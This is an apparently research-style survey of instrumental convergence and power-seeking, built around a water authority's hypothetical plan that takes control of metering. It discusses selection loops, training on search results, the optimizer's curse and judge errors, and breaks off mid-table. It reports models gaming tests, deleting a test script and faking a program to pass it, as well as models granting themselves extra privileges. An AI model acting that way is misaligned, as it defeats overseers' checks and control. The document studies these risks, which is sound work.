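Thorstad doubts that the theorems support much fear of catastrophe. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

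He also questions what the counting predicts. An agent acts on the rewards it has, so shuffled versions of them don't affect its choice. The count matters only if designers could easily have given it a shuffled version, which would need a separate argument. For example, someone who meets an old lady can help, mug, insult or murder her. Most shufflings of the true moral values would favour something other than helping, but that is no reason to expect an agent with even modest morals to harm her.

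In another of his examples, designers replace the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough to contain a copy of all the other futures, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. A sophisticated agent might see that the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them similarly, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what it will do. But if the agent would go to Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make it harmless. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) extends the criticism to a leading informal argument as well as the theorems.

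Thorstad also draws on the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who found that if we assume little about how agents are designed, we should expect them to favour keeping their options open, keeping their current goals and leaving less to chance. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes these tendencies as biases, not guarantees. Gallow adds that disempowering people could close off options, since it may leave fewer agents to deal with.

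These are good objections to a prediction of world takeover, but they give the water authority less reassurance. The metering plan falls far short of disempowering humanity, so a much weaker tendency to seek power would be enough to produce it. Thorstad's reluctance to rob a bank comes from his other values, whereas the argmax rule ranks plans only by the forecast for supply.

A simpler theorem fits the authority's case better. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares modelled an agent that allocates resources among regions of the world. If the agent is indifferent to a region, it takes resources from there whenever doing so brings a gain elsewhere. If it cares about the region's condition by at most $c$, it takes them once the gain exceeds $c$. Thorstad finds the result plausible but unsurprising. It describes the authority's rule quite well if "who controls the metering" replaces the region.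 A forecast of supply gives no weight to who is in control, so any gain is enough. Thorstad also points out that designers set the weights and could give the human region a large one, and the authority likewise writes its own target.

### When more power is worth having

Tarsney defends a moderate version of instrumental convergence. He models agents that maximise expected utility in a tree of choices and chance events. Their goals are random, with no goal ruled out and probabilities that stay the same when the outcomes are shuffled. One position gives more power than another if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes.

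A random agent is more likely than not to choose a position that offers every distribution another does and some extra ones. If the position extends the range in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1 and would accept at least a small risk to get it. Staying in operation, gathering free information and having more money roughly fit this description. An option for the water authority to buy emergency water would also fit if it cost nothing and carried no obligation.

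Real choices are seldom that simple, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents prefer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The first position lets an agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to 25% and leaves the rest at one in twelve each. If only one outcome is bad for the agent, it prefers the first position, which gives it a 100% chance of a good result instead of 92%. If only one outcome is good, it prefers the second, which gives it a 25% chance instead of 11%. Predicting the choice therefore requires knowing something about the agent's goal.

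The authority's goal is known. It wants only to avoid empty taps, so most possible futures satisfy that goal. It therefore gains most from powers that prevent a disaster, such as emergency purchasing, and little from the power to bring about a particular future.

Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which is attractive for almost any goal unless the drawbacks are very large or the agent's prospects are already good. It predicts less when the agent has strong rivals. A water utility, for example, has to deal with neighbours, courts and a budget, so more control may only bring it more trouble. Tarsney also leaves open the question of when gaining power means taking it from others. A contract term that stops officials from switching off meter-reading software takes power from them, while using the software to read meters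 does not.

### Asking for a plan or running a loop

Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. They accept that a user could turn it into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal and feeding it the observations that follow each action.

In the forum discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter wrote that anyone who acts on the system's advice has an agent. A second commenter disagreed, arguing that agents are worrying because they select their outputs to cause some outcome even if people try to prevent it, so the outputs have to change with people's responses. An oracle, this commenter said, selects its answers by a criterion such as truth, which doesn't depend on how anyone will respond. The second commenter conceded that a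 user could get more agency out of an oracle by running it in a feedback loop, which could easily become dangerous, or by asking it for plans, which was much less worrying. The first commenter was less sure, and asked about people who put code written by an oracle straight into a robot.

The commenter didn't explain the difference, but there are good reasons for it. A plan's writer has to foresee everything on the day of writing, and officials can read the plan before they adopt it. A loop can respond to what the officials do, for example by proposing another purchase an hour after they cancel one. An hourly choice from a menu of eight could also add up to 72 bits of selection in a day, if each choice builds on the last.

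This distinction works well for the reservoir and the leak repairs, but the metering plan is a written plan for setting up a loop. An authority that asked only for a document would end up with a running system, as the owner in Veedrac's story nearly did.

### When control of metering raises the forecast

A made-up example shows how the answer can change with the time horizon. Suppose that if the authority repairs its leaks, supply still fails in 5% of years. The metering software cuts this to 2%, but there is a 10% chance that its installation goes wrong and supply fails at the outset. The forecasts for an unbroken supply are then:

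| Years | Leak repair | Metering plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 88.2% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 84.7% |
| 4 | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| 5 | 77.4% | 81.4% |
| 10 | 59.9% | 73.5% |

Gaining control sets a plan back at first but helps it every year afterwards, so an argmax rule picks leak repair for targets of up to three years and the metering plan for targets of four years or more.

Difficulty matters because control can only prevent failures that would otherwise have happened. In a rainy region where supply fails one year in a thousand after leak repair, the forecast chance of five years without a failure is already 99.5%. The metering plan could improve on that by at most half a percentage point, and its installation risk is far larger.

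The permanence of the control needs a separate explanation, because being hard to switch off doesn't make the software better at buying water. Permanence raises the forecast only if the officials are a likely cause of failure. Suppose they can cancel the software's control and, in one year in 200, do so just before a drought. The yearly risk rises from 2% to 2.5%, and the five-year forecast falls from 81.4% to 79.3%. The rule then selects the version that nobody can cancel. This resembles the result about the "off" state, except that here no system has a goal of staying on. If the officials caught more of the software's mistakes than they made themselves, the version they can cancel would have the better forecast.

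With these numbers, the alignment tax, which is the difference between the two versions of the plan, is only 2.1 points. The authority could accept this loss by deducting three points from any plan its officials cannot reverse, which is a way of setting Benson-Tilsen and Soares's $c$. It could instead count supply as secure only if the officials can still cancel every purchase. Accepting any plan with a forecast above 75% would help less. Leak repair and both versions of the metering plan pass that test, so choosing at random among the three would still select the permanent version a third of the time, and more often if the proposer had filled the menu with copies of it.

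The bound of $n \cdot q(D)$ holds even if nobody can recognise lasting control in a two-hundred-page plan, but a deduction for lasting control works only if somebody can. The wording of the target has the same weakness. For example, a contract may let the officials cancel at any time but charge a fee that no water authority could pay. If the forecast treats this as a right to cancel, a search through a million drafts will favour contracts with such a fee.

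## How training builds the search for high-scoring plans into the proposer

In the earlier examples, the dangerous proposer compared a million drafts before it submitted a menu. Training can do most of that comparison in advance, a few drafts at a time. Afterwards, the first plans the model writes tend to be the ones that would have won such a search, so it can write just eight plans and submit them all.

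### Imitating the winners

Suppose the water authority starts with a model that imitates its engineers, and one in a million of the model's drafts is a dangerous plan like the metering plan. The model writes menus of eight plans for many planning problems, and the argmax rule picks one plan from each menu. Developers then train the model to imitate the picks. The retrained model writes the next batch of menus, and the process repeats.

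The effect is easy to calculate under two assumptions. One is that a dangerous plan always wins if the menu contains one. The other is that imitation is exact, so the retrained model writes dangerous plans at the same rate at which the rule picked them. Let $q_t$ be the dangerous share of the model's drafts after $t$ rounds. With $n$ independent drafts on a menu, the pick is safe only if all $n$ are safe:

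$$1-q_{t+1} = (1-q_t)^n$$

Every round raises the safe share to the $n$th power, so after $T$ rounds

$$q_T = 1-(1-q_0)^{n^T}$$

With menus of eight, the dangerous share rises from one in a million to about 23% after six rounds and 88% after seven, even though the chooser never supplies more than 3 bits of selection at a time.

The change is fast because the equivalent number of drafts grows eightfold each round. Since $8^7$ is about 2.1 million, one draft from the model after seven rounds is as likely to be dangerous as the best of 2.1 million drafts from the original model. In the earlier notation, each retraining turns $P$, the distribution of final choices, into the next $q$. The chooser's 3 bits become part of the proposer, and the chooser then adds 3 more. The model itself discards no drafts, so asking how many it discards wouldn't reveal any of this.

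### When the assumptions fail

While dangerous plans are rare, a menu of $n$ plans seldom contains more than one, so if a lone dangerous plan wins with probability $w$, each round multiplies the dangerous share by about $nw$. With menus of eight and a 50% chance of winning, the share grows fourfold per round, and dangerous plans take about ten rounds to go from one in a million to common. If the official picks at random, the chance is one in eight and the share doesn't change. If the official picks a dangerous plan only 5% of the time when one is on the menu, the share shrinks by about 60% per round. The loop strengthens whatever preference the chooser has, so someone who reliably rejects power-seeking plans trains the model to stop writing them.

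How common a dangerous plan becomes also depends on whether it is among the very best or only good. A plan that beats 99.9% of the original drafts but loses to the rest is about 300 times as common after three rounds of training as at the start, and about 70 times as common after four. By the fifth round it has practically vanished because better plans have replaced it. A developer who checked the model after three rounds would therefore overestimate how common the plan would be after more training, and in other cases an early check could just as easily lead to an underestimate.

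Inexact imitation usually slows the loop without stopping it. Suppose the developers mix the picks with an equal number of plans that engineers wrote, which contain one dangerous plan in a million:

| Rounds | Dangerous share, training on picks only | Dangerous share, half picks and half engineers' plans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 23% | 0.5% |
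| 7 | 88% | 1.9% |
| 8 | over 99.99% | 7% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 43% |

In the mixed case, the share levels off just below 50%. The engineers' plans have to make up more than seven eighths of the training examples to stop the growth at the start. At nine tenths, the dangerous share settles at about 4.5 in a million.

A small amount of data gives more protection. If each round has only 1,000 menus, there is a 0.8% chance that the first 8,000 drafts include a dangerous one. Otherwise, a model that could only copy would have nothing dangerous to copy. If one dangerous plan turns up and wins, its share jumps to 0.1%, and four more rounds bring it to about 98%. But language models do more than copy, so if plans that give the software slightly more control tend to win, the model may learn that pattern, extend it, and arrive at the metering plan without having seen an example.

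### A Go program that trained on its own search

Researchers built this loop to make board-game programs stronger. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced *expert iteration* and tried it on the game of Hex. The "expert" is a tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies. The "apprentice" is a neural network that learns to imitate the moves chosen by the search, then suggests moves for the next search to consider. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) calls the result a cycle of mutual improvement and describes the game-playing program AlphaZero in the same terms.

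The best-known case is AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. It started from random play and learned only from games against itself. DeepMind (2017) described it as its own teacher. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain how the teaching works. In each position the network gives every move a probability $p$ and forecasts the winner with a number $v$. A search guided by those outputs runs 1,600 simulated continuations and returns its own move probabilities $\pi$, which usually favour much stronger moves. When the game is over and the winner $z$ is known, training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

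$$(z-v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

The first term penalises bad forecasts, and the last keeps the weights small. The middle term is the imitation step, and it is smallest when the network gives each move the same probability as the search did.

Silver and colleagues then measured how well the network played without search, using Elo ratings, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185 with search. The network alone, which played its most probable move without looking ahead, rated 3,055. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015, rated 3,144, but it needed a search running on 176 graphics processors. So the newer network played nearly as well without search as the older program did with it. Search still added more than 2,000 points to AlphaGo Zero's rating, so the network's imitation of the search was far from exact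 even after 40 days of training.

The network also moved away from human play. The researchers trained a second network of the same design on human games. The second network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later played previously unknown variants more often. This is harmless in Go, since a move affects nothing outside the board and the rules settle who won. It would be worrying in a model that writes plans for a water authority, because the reason to expect safe plans from it is that they resemble human ones.

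### Training the proposer during a search

Several recent systems have a language model write candidate programs or mathematical constructions, which ordinary software then scores. In some, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, the model's weights never change. Instead, the system stores earlier attempts and puts promising ones into the next prompt.

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, trained the model while it searched. Their system, TTT-Discover, spends 50 steps on a single problem. At each step an openly available model, gpt-oss-120b, writes 512 candidates, building on earlier ones that a selection rule has picked out, and the system adjusts the model towards the best of them. A run costs about $500. Ordinary reinforcement learning would raise the average reward, but a discovery needs only one excellent candidate. TTT-Discover therefore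 maximises

$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big]$$

where $R$ is a candidate's reward. The exponential gives the best candidates extra weight, and the larger $\beta$ is, the closer the method comes to imitating only the winner.

As a baseline, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had the frozen model write the same number of candidates, 25,600, and kept the best one:

| Problem | Frozen model, best of 25,600 | Model trained during the search | Best earlier result |
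|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős overlap bound (lower is better) | 0.380906 | 0.380876 | 0.380924 |
| Second autocorrelation bound (higher is better) | 0.9344 | 0.9591 | 0.9610 |
| Graphics-chip program, microseconds (lower is better) | 5,390 | 1,161 | 1,371 |
| Scheduling contest, points (higher is better) | 772.4 million | 848.41 million | 848.37 million |
| Cleaning noisy cell data, score (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

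Training beat plain sampling in every row, but its advantage over the best frozen systems was less consistent. AlphaEvolve, which uses frozen models, still holds the autocorrelation record. In the scheduling contest, the trained model beat the earlier best, an agent built on frozen commercial models, by a few thousandths of a percent. On the cell data, a frozen model that could build on its earlier attempts scored 0.70, almost the same as the trained model.

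In a separate comparison on the graphics-chip problem, training made a large difference only when the search also gave the model better starting points. The full system reached 1,203 microseconds. Without training, but with the same rule for building on earlier attempts, the best time was 2,061. With training but no reuse of earlier attempts, it was 5,274, hardly better than the 5,352 that the frozen model reached by sampling alone.

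Training can also make a model's drafts more alike, which would leave the chooser with eight near-copies. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) tests one remedy on four of the same mathematical problems. It trains five small add-ons to a single model and tries to keep their proposals different.

Freezing a model stops the loop from adding more selection, but it doesn't undo the model's earlier training. In *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, Li (2026) used a frozen commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, to improve the settings of four small machine-learning systems. The model proposed a change, a test scored it, and a rule decided whether to keep it. When tuning a language model to classify the sentiment of film reviews, the first accepted proposal raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points and the second by less than one. More elaborate acceptance rules didn't help, so most of the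 improvement came from the model's existing knowledge of what to propose. When tuning an image classifier, two of three runs ended with the same values for all 16 settings. The tasks were small and had only three runs each, but the results fit the earlier division of labour, in which the chooser contributes a few bits and the proposer supplies the rest.

### What different rewards reinforce

The loop above rewards a draft for being chosen, so its effect depends on the chooser. Under the argmax rule, the draft with the best forecast of the eight wins. If an official chooses, a draft wins by appealing to her, perhaps through a low price or a confident summary. If she dislikes giving up control and notices the clause in the metering plan that gives it up, her choices will train the model away from that plan. If she tends to miss the clause, training favours drafts that make it easy to miss.

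Developers can also reward every draft directly for its forecast, without a menu. This is much faster, because a predictor can score a million drafts overnight and nobody has to adopt any of them, but no person reads most of the plans that shape the model. In the made-up forecasts of the previous section, the metering plan scored best for any target of four years or more. A model trained on such targets would learn to propose taking control of metering, and also to write plans that the predictor overrates.

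Rewarding measured results removes the incentive to write plans that only look good in a forecast. But the metering plan's advantage in that example was real, so rewarding measured results would reinforce it too. Rewarding either forecasts or results is *outcome-based training*, and neither distinguishes a plan that works because it is well designed from one that works because it takes control.

Measured results also arrive slowly. A target of five years' supply takes five years to check, so developers are likely to reward something they can measure sooner, such as the number of complaints in the first month. TTT-Discover works on problems that a computer can score within minutes, but even those scores are incomplete. The reward for the graphics-chip programs covered only speed and the competition's own tests of correctness. The programs saved time partly by storing numbers at lower precision.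 The competition's organisers reviewed them and said that the rules allowed this but that it could make results unstable in full workloads.

A proposer may also improve the measurement rather than the result. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) gave AI models computer administration tasks with automatic tests and recorded several cases of this. After 15 failed attempts to configure a server, GPT-5.2 deleted the test script. GPT-5 mini couldn't build a database program, so it wrote a fake one that returned the answers the tests expected. The researchers weren't training the models, but a developer who rewarded passed tests would have reinforced both tricks. The metering plan could allow something similar, since it gives the software control of the meters that record whether supply failed.

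### Selection that nobody calls training

A company could create the same loop without meaning to. Suppose it sells a plan-writing model to a hundred water authorities and records which options they adopt. Its engineers include those records in the next round of training because they seem to show what customers want. If most of the authorities use the argmax rule, this training rewards the model for high forecasts.

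Product tests can build this search into the proposer without changing any weights. The company gives half its customers one version of the model and half another, and keeps the version whose plans perform better. By the bound for menus, this can at most double the chance of a dangerous plan compared with picking a version at random, which is 1 bit of selection. Monthly tests can apply at most 12 bits a year, if each new pair of versions starts from the last winner.

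Developers also save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training, and often release the one that does best on some test. Choosing among 16 checkpoints allows up to 4 bits of selection. How much this selects for power-seeking depends on how different the checkpoints are and on whether those that do best on the test are also power-seeking. A rule that kept the results of deployed plans out of training would also have to cover product tests and the choice of checkpoints.

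### Evidence on power-seeking

The 2023 MACHIAVELLI benchmark was an early attempt to measure whether agents that pursue rewards also seek power. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, describes it as a set of text-based stories in which an agent picks from a menu of possible actions and earns rewards for reaching goals. Agents trained by reinforcement learning without ethical restrictions were the best at reaching the goals and had the highest rate of unethical behaviour. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) reports the same pattern. Its reinforcement-learning agent scored the most points, with significantly more ethical violations and power-seeking than the agents based on language models, which scored much lower. Adding an "artificial conscience" to the reinforcement-learning agent reduced its unethical actions but also lowered its score.

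This is good evidence that reward can teach an agent to prefer power-seeking options when they earn points. But the game writes the options and the agent only chooses among them, so the experiment can't show which options a proposer would write.

InstrumentalEval comes closer to testing a proposer, because it scores written answers. It has 76 tasks in six categories, including evading shutdown, hacking and deception. In one task, the model is organising a climate conference that influential sceptics plan to attend, and it must explain what it would do, including steps people might not notice at once. Yufei He and colleagues introduced the test in 2025 to find out whether language models trained by direct reinforcement learning pursue such goals more than models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people are likely to prefer. Such a comparison is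 inherently difficult because two finished models usually differ in much more than their rewards.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, got around this by following one model through its training. They used OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers have published its intermediate checkpoints. The model first learned from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and then by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, mainly in mathematics and coding. Another AI model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer showed the behaviour in question:

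| Stage | Answers judged instrumental, out of 76 |
|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 19 (25.0%) |
| After training on pairs of answers | 29 (38.2%) |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 (46.1%) |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 (22.4%) |
| Final model | 9 (11.8%) |

The final model gave fewer such answers than the version from before reinforcement learning began. In a larger model from the same family, the count fell from 27 to 17 between the same two points, though Alparslan and colleagues didn't test the stages in between. These results contradict the simple prediction that more reinforcement learning means more power-seeking. The choice of checkpoint also matters a lot, because the model at step 200 gave nearly four times as many of these answers as the final one.

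These figures may be unreliable. A second AI judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the answers at the peak, compared with 88% at the end. The experimenters also capped responses at 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. Reinforcement learning often makes reasoning models write longer responses, so part of the late decline could come from answers cut off before reaching a plan.

Small changes to a prompt can have a larger effect than this whole course of training. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) added a short instruction to the end of the InstrumentalEval prompts, either encouraging or discouraging the behaviour. For the 30-billion-parameter Instruct version of Qwen3, the two instructions produced rates that differed by 79 percentage points, and the discouraging one brought the rate down to low single digits. A score on this test therefore depends on the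 prompt as well as the model. An authority that asked for "the most effective plan, whatever it takes" might get quite different options from one that asked for plans its officials could reverse.

Like MACHIAVELLI, *SysAdmin* tests agents that take actions, but it uses realistic work. Azarm and colleagues put seven commercial models in charge of an isolated Linux computer and gave them sequences of ten tasks, such as creating a user account or securing remote access. Each task could be completed adequately by ordinary means, but a model could also take more than it needed, for example by giving itself permanent administrator rights. Across 2,800 tasks, an AI judge flagged 51 as power-seeking, and human reviewers upheld 40 of those, or 1.4% of all tasks. After correction, rates for individual models ranged from zero to 5.6%. The judge can recognise blatant cases, since it flagged every run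 in which the researchers explicitly told a model to gain privileges and resist being stopped.

The models misbehaved more on longer tasks, at a rate of 8.7% when a model took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% when it took five or fewer. This would fit the idea that models are more likely to seek power when a task is hard. But much of what the judge flagged in runs by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest-scoring model, was confusion, such as starting on the next task in the list before anyone had assigned it. GPT-5.2 also showed a significant link between the number of turns and power-seeking, but Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast did not.

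*SysAdmin* doesn't compare models before and after reinforcement learning, so it can't show what the training contributed. But it gives a rough idea of how common mild power-seeking is in commercial models. If a proposer wrote dangerous options 1.4% of the time, a menu of eight would include at least one about 11% of the time, and the loop would raise their share to 60% in two rounds. However, most of the flagged behaviour was far less serious than the metering plan, and an agent that oversteps while working isn't the same as a model that recommends overstepping. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) notes that experimenters often measure power-seeking by whether a model resists being shut down, but a proposer could pass that test and still write contracts that take control away from officials.

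### Why training may not have this effect

A model may learn only the skill it is rewarded for. Alparslan and colleagues point out that solving a mathematics problem gives a model little reason to acquire resources or deceive anyone. They also cite research suggesting that this kind of training mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, by changing relatively small parts of the network. TTT-Discover fits this description. It wrote fast programs for graphics chips by combining steps and moving less data through memory, techniques that human programmers also use. Rewarding a model for scheduling pipe repairs may likewise only make it better at that task.

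This argument is persuasive for narrow tasks, and many useful proposers could have narrow tasks. It is weaker for the authority's five-year target, where taking control can raise a plan's score. The most direct test would be to train a model on forecasts for such plans and then count the power-seeking options in its menus, but none of these experiments did this.

A model's other training may also keep it from proposing such plans. Developers already train commercial models to refuse harmful requests and respect people's authority, which may partly explain the low rates in *SysAdmin*. In those tests, Claude Opus 4.6 never gave itself extra privileges or concealed what it was doing. When Azarm and colleagues warned that they would terminate models with low scores, it went back to repair earlier failures and said openly that it was doing so.

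If such a disposition only makes dangerous drafts a thousand times rarer at the start, it delays the result by little more than three rounds, because their share grows about eightfold each round. Developers can hold the share down indefinitely by renewing the disposition after every round, if the training removes enough of the remaining dangerous drafts. Removing 90% of them turns the eightfold growth into a 20% decline per round, but removing 80% still leaves the share growing. The training also has to work on whichever plans the loop is favouring at that point. If one version of the metering plan looks harmless enough to escape removal, its share keeps growing eightfold each round.

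## Options that exploit the chooser's errors

In most of the examples so far, the forecasts were correct, and the metering plan won because it would have kept the taps running. But real predictors make mistakes, so a search for high forecasts finds plans that the predictor overrates as well as good ones. Eight plans from a long search are therefore harder to judge than eight plans that engineers wrote, even if none of them involves seeking power.

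### The optimizer's curse

Suppose every plan a proposer could write has the same 80% chance of securing supply. The predictor's forecasts are right on average, but they have random errors that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of three percentage points. The authority adopts the plan with the best forecast. Since the plans are equally good, this is the plan with the largest error in its favour.

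Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*. *Optimism* is the amount by which a predictor's forecast for an option exceeds the option's real result. For a plan picked at random, it averages zero. For the best-looking of $n$ plans, it averages $m_n$ standard deviations, where

$$m_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\; n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

Here $\varphi$ is the bell curve and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of errors smaller than $x$. The result is about 1.4 for the best of eight and about 4.9 for the best of a million. In the example, the best of eight plans appears to have an 84.3% chance of success and the best of a million appears to have a 94.6% chance, though both have an 80% chance.

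The chooser sees eight plans either way. If engineers wrote them, the forecasts typically range from about 76% to 84%, and most are close to the truth. If the proposer picked the top eight of a million, the forecasts range from about 93% to 95%, and every one is at least 12 points too high. An official who knows about the curse might subtract 1.4 standard deviations because she is choosing among eight, but she would still overestimate the plan she chose by about ten points. To make the right correction, she would need to know how many drafts the proposer compared.

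She would also need to know how often the predictor makes very large errors. Suppose the errors follow a Laplace distribution instead of a normal one, with the same standard deviation but more extreme values. The expected overestimate of the top-rated option hardly changes when there are eight options, but with a million it doubles to about 9.7 standard deviations. A test on ordinary menus of eight would not distinguish the two predictors.

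A second predictor with unrelated errors would expose the problem, because it would rate all eight plans at about 80%. Unrelated errors are hard to get if one AI model both writes the plans and forecasts their results. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images, and each model judged wrong answers without being told which model had written them. For all six, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the model had written it itself. At those ratios, a model that accepts 30% of other models' wrong answers would accept 50% to 79% of its own.

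### When more search gives a worse plan

Plans usually differ in quality, so a search finds real improvements as well as errors. If real quality varies as much as the errors do, and both are normally distributed, half of the winner's apparent lead over the average plan is real. The winner among a million plans is then actually 3.4 standard deviations better than average, compared with 1.0 for the winner among eight. The authority will get a worse plan than it expected, but it still gains from the longer search.

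The gain can disappear if the predictor has a rare, large blind spot. Suppose the real chances of ordinary plans are centred on 75% with a standard deviation of three points, and the predictor gets all of them right. One draft in 100,000 relies on a river that several other towns also plan to use in a drought. The predictor overlooks this and forecasts 95%, although the real chance is 60%. On average, the argmax rule then gives these results:

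| Drafts compared | Forecast for the adopted plan | Real chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 79.3% | 79.3% |
| 1,000 | 84.8% | 84.5% |
| 10,000 | 87.4% | 84.0% |
| 100,000 | 92.5% | 70.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 95.0% | 60.0% |

The authority sees only the forecasts, which keep improving. A batch of a million drafts contains ten river plans on average, and 78% of batches contain enough to fill all eight places on the menu. In those batches, an official who distrusts the top plan and takes the fourth would still get a river plan.

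### One predictor and three sources of options

In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a setting where they could check every forecast. Their predictor is a neural network that forecasts where a simulated four-legged robot will end up in a maze after a short series of movements. A series scores well if its forecast end point is close to a target. The researchers saved 300 moments in the simulator. For each one, they collected eight candidate series from each of three sources and ran all 24 from that same saved moment.

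The optimized candidates came from a planner that starts with random movements and adjusts them for up to 90 steps to improve the predictor's score. Each of the eight was the best-scoring result of a separate search from 100 starting points. The recorded actions were movements the robot made from similar positions in the training data, regardless of the target. The learned proposals came from a network that learned from the recordings which movements lead from one place to another. It was trained on the places the robot actually reached, not on the predictor's scores.

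The predictor stayed the same throughout, but its usefulness depended heavily on who wrote the options:

| Source of the eight candidates | Rank correlation of forecasts with results | Predictor picked the best of eight | Real error of its pick | Average optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized against the predictor | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
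| Learned proposals | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

The predictor's ranking of the optimized candidates was useless, and its forecasts placed them far closer to the target than they ended up. A rank correlation of 1 means the forecasts put the candidates in the right order, and 0 means the order was no better than random. Picking at random finds the best of eight candidates 12.5% of the time. Errors are squared distances from the target in the network's internal units, so lower is better. Optimism is the real error minus the forecast error.

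The learned proposals were skilfully aimed at the current target, and they gave the best result with the least optimism. This suggests that the harm came from optimizing against the scorer, not from the proposer's skill. The search still produced good options, since the predictor's picks among the optimized candidates ended up closer to the target than its picks among the recorded actions, which took no account of the target. But the predictor could no longer choose effectively among the optimized candidates.

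Some of the loss may arise because eight winners of similar searches are probably close in real quality, which makes them hard to rank. But this would not explain why their values were overestimated by about nine times as much as those of the recorded actions.

A second test, on 720 saved moments, followed the search as it ran. The real error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first ten steps, reached 22.8 after 30, and was back up to 23.4 after 90. The forecast error kept falling all the while, and optimism nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. Liu and colleagues explain the pattern by writing the forecast error as the real error minus the optimism $\epsilon$. A step that lowers the forecast error then moves the actions $a$ in the direction

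$$-\nabla_a C_{\text{forecast}} = -\nabla_a C_{\text{real}} + \nabla_a\,\epsilon$$

The search can raise the predicted score by improving the real result or by increasing the predictor's error, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which happened. Choosing from a fixed list requires less accuracy from the predictor. If it overrates every option by the same amount, their order is still correct.

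A little optimization helped when it stayed close to the learned proposals. In one set of full maze runs, the robot reached its goal 84.0% of the time when the predictor only chose among proposals. Adding two adjustment steps, with a penalty for moving far from the original proposal, raised this to 94.7%, but with 20 steps it was 90.7%. The original planner, which ran a long search that wasn't tied to the proposals, reached the goal 72.0% of the time on the same tasks.

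The finding about sources should apply beyond mazes better than the numbers. Liu and colleagues could calculate how a slight change in each movement would affect the score. A proposer that writes plans in words lacks such direct guidance, although training it on forecasts provides something similar. The proposal network also learned from many recordings of a robot reaching places. No water authority has thousands of records of completed five-year plans, and a proposer that learned from the few available might write plans no better than the engineers' own. The robot's mistakes only wasted time, so the experiment doesn't test whether overrated plans tend to involve seeking power.

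### Capable proposers make subtler mistakes

A model's skill can make the options it writes harder to judge, even if nobody optimizes against the judge. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then had the same models mark the solutions as correct or incorrect. The markers rejected wrong solutions less often when stronger models had written them. Weak models' errors tended to be easy to spot. When GPT-4o filtered the solutions, the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 closed about three quarters of its gap with the 27-billion-parameter version.

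This qualifies the result from the maze, where the skilled proposer caused no such trouble. A capable proposer makes fewer mistakes, but the chooser misses a larger share of them. A water authority usually benefits overall, unless the remaining mistakes are also the most serious.

However, the chooser doesn't need to be as capable as the proposer. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested three models on difficult mathematics problems and found that all three judged the steps of their own solutions correctly more often than they wrote correct steps. Proofs are unusually easy to check because each step follows from earlier ones, whereas a plan that depends on future rainfall can't be checked this way.

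### Forecasts that can block an action

Some developers already put a predictor between an AI agent and its actions. The agent proposes an action, the predictor forecasts the consequences, and a rule blocks the action if the forecast risk is too high. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2026) compares three setups. In the first, the agent had no forecasts. In the second, it could ask for a forecast but was free to ignore it. In the third and strictest, the predictor checked each eligible action, and the agent had to revise any blocked action.

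They tested four models on digital office work, such as filing a compliance report without accessing or releasing private data. The same model served as agent and predictor. Each cell below gives a safety score, then a task completion score, both out of 100:

| Model | No forecasts | Forecasts as advice | Forecasts can block |
|---|---|---|---|
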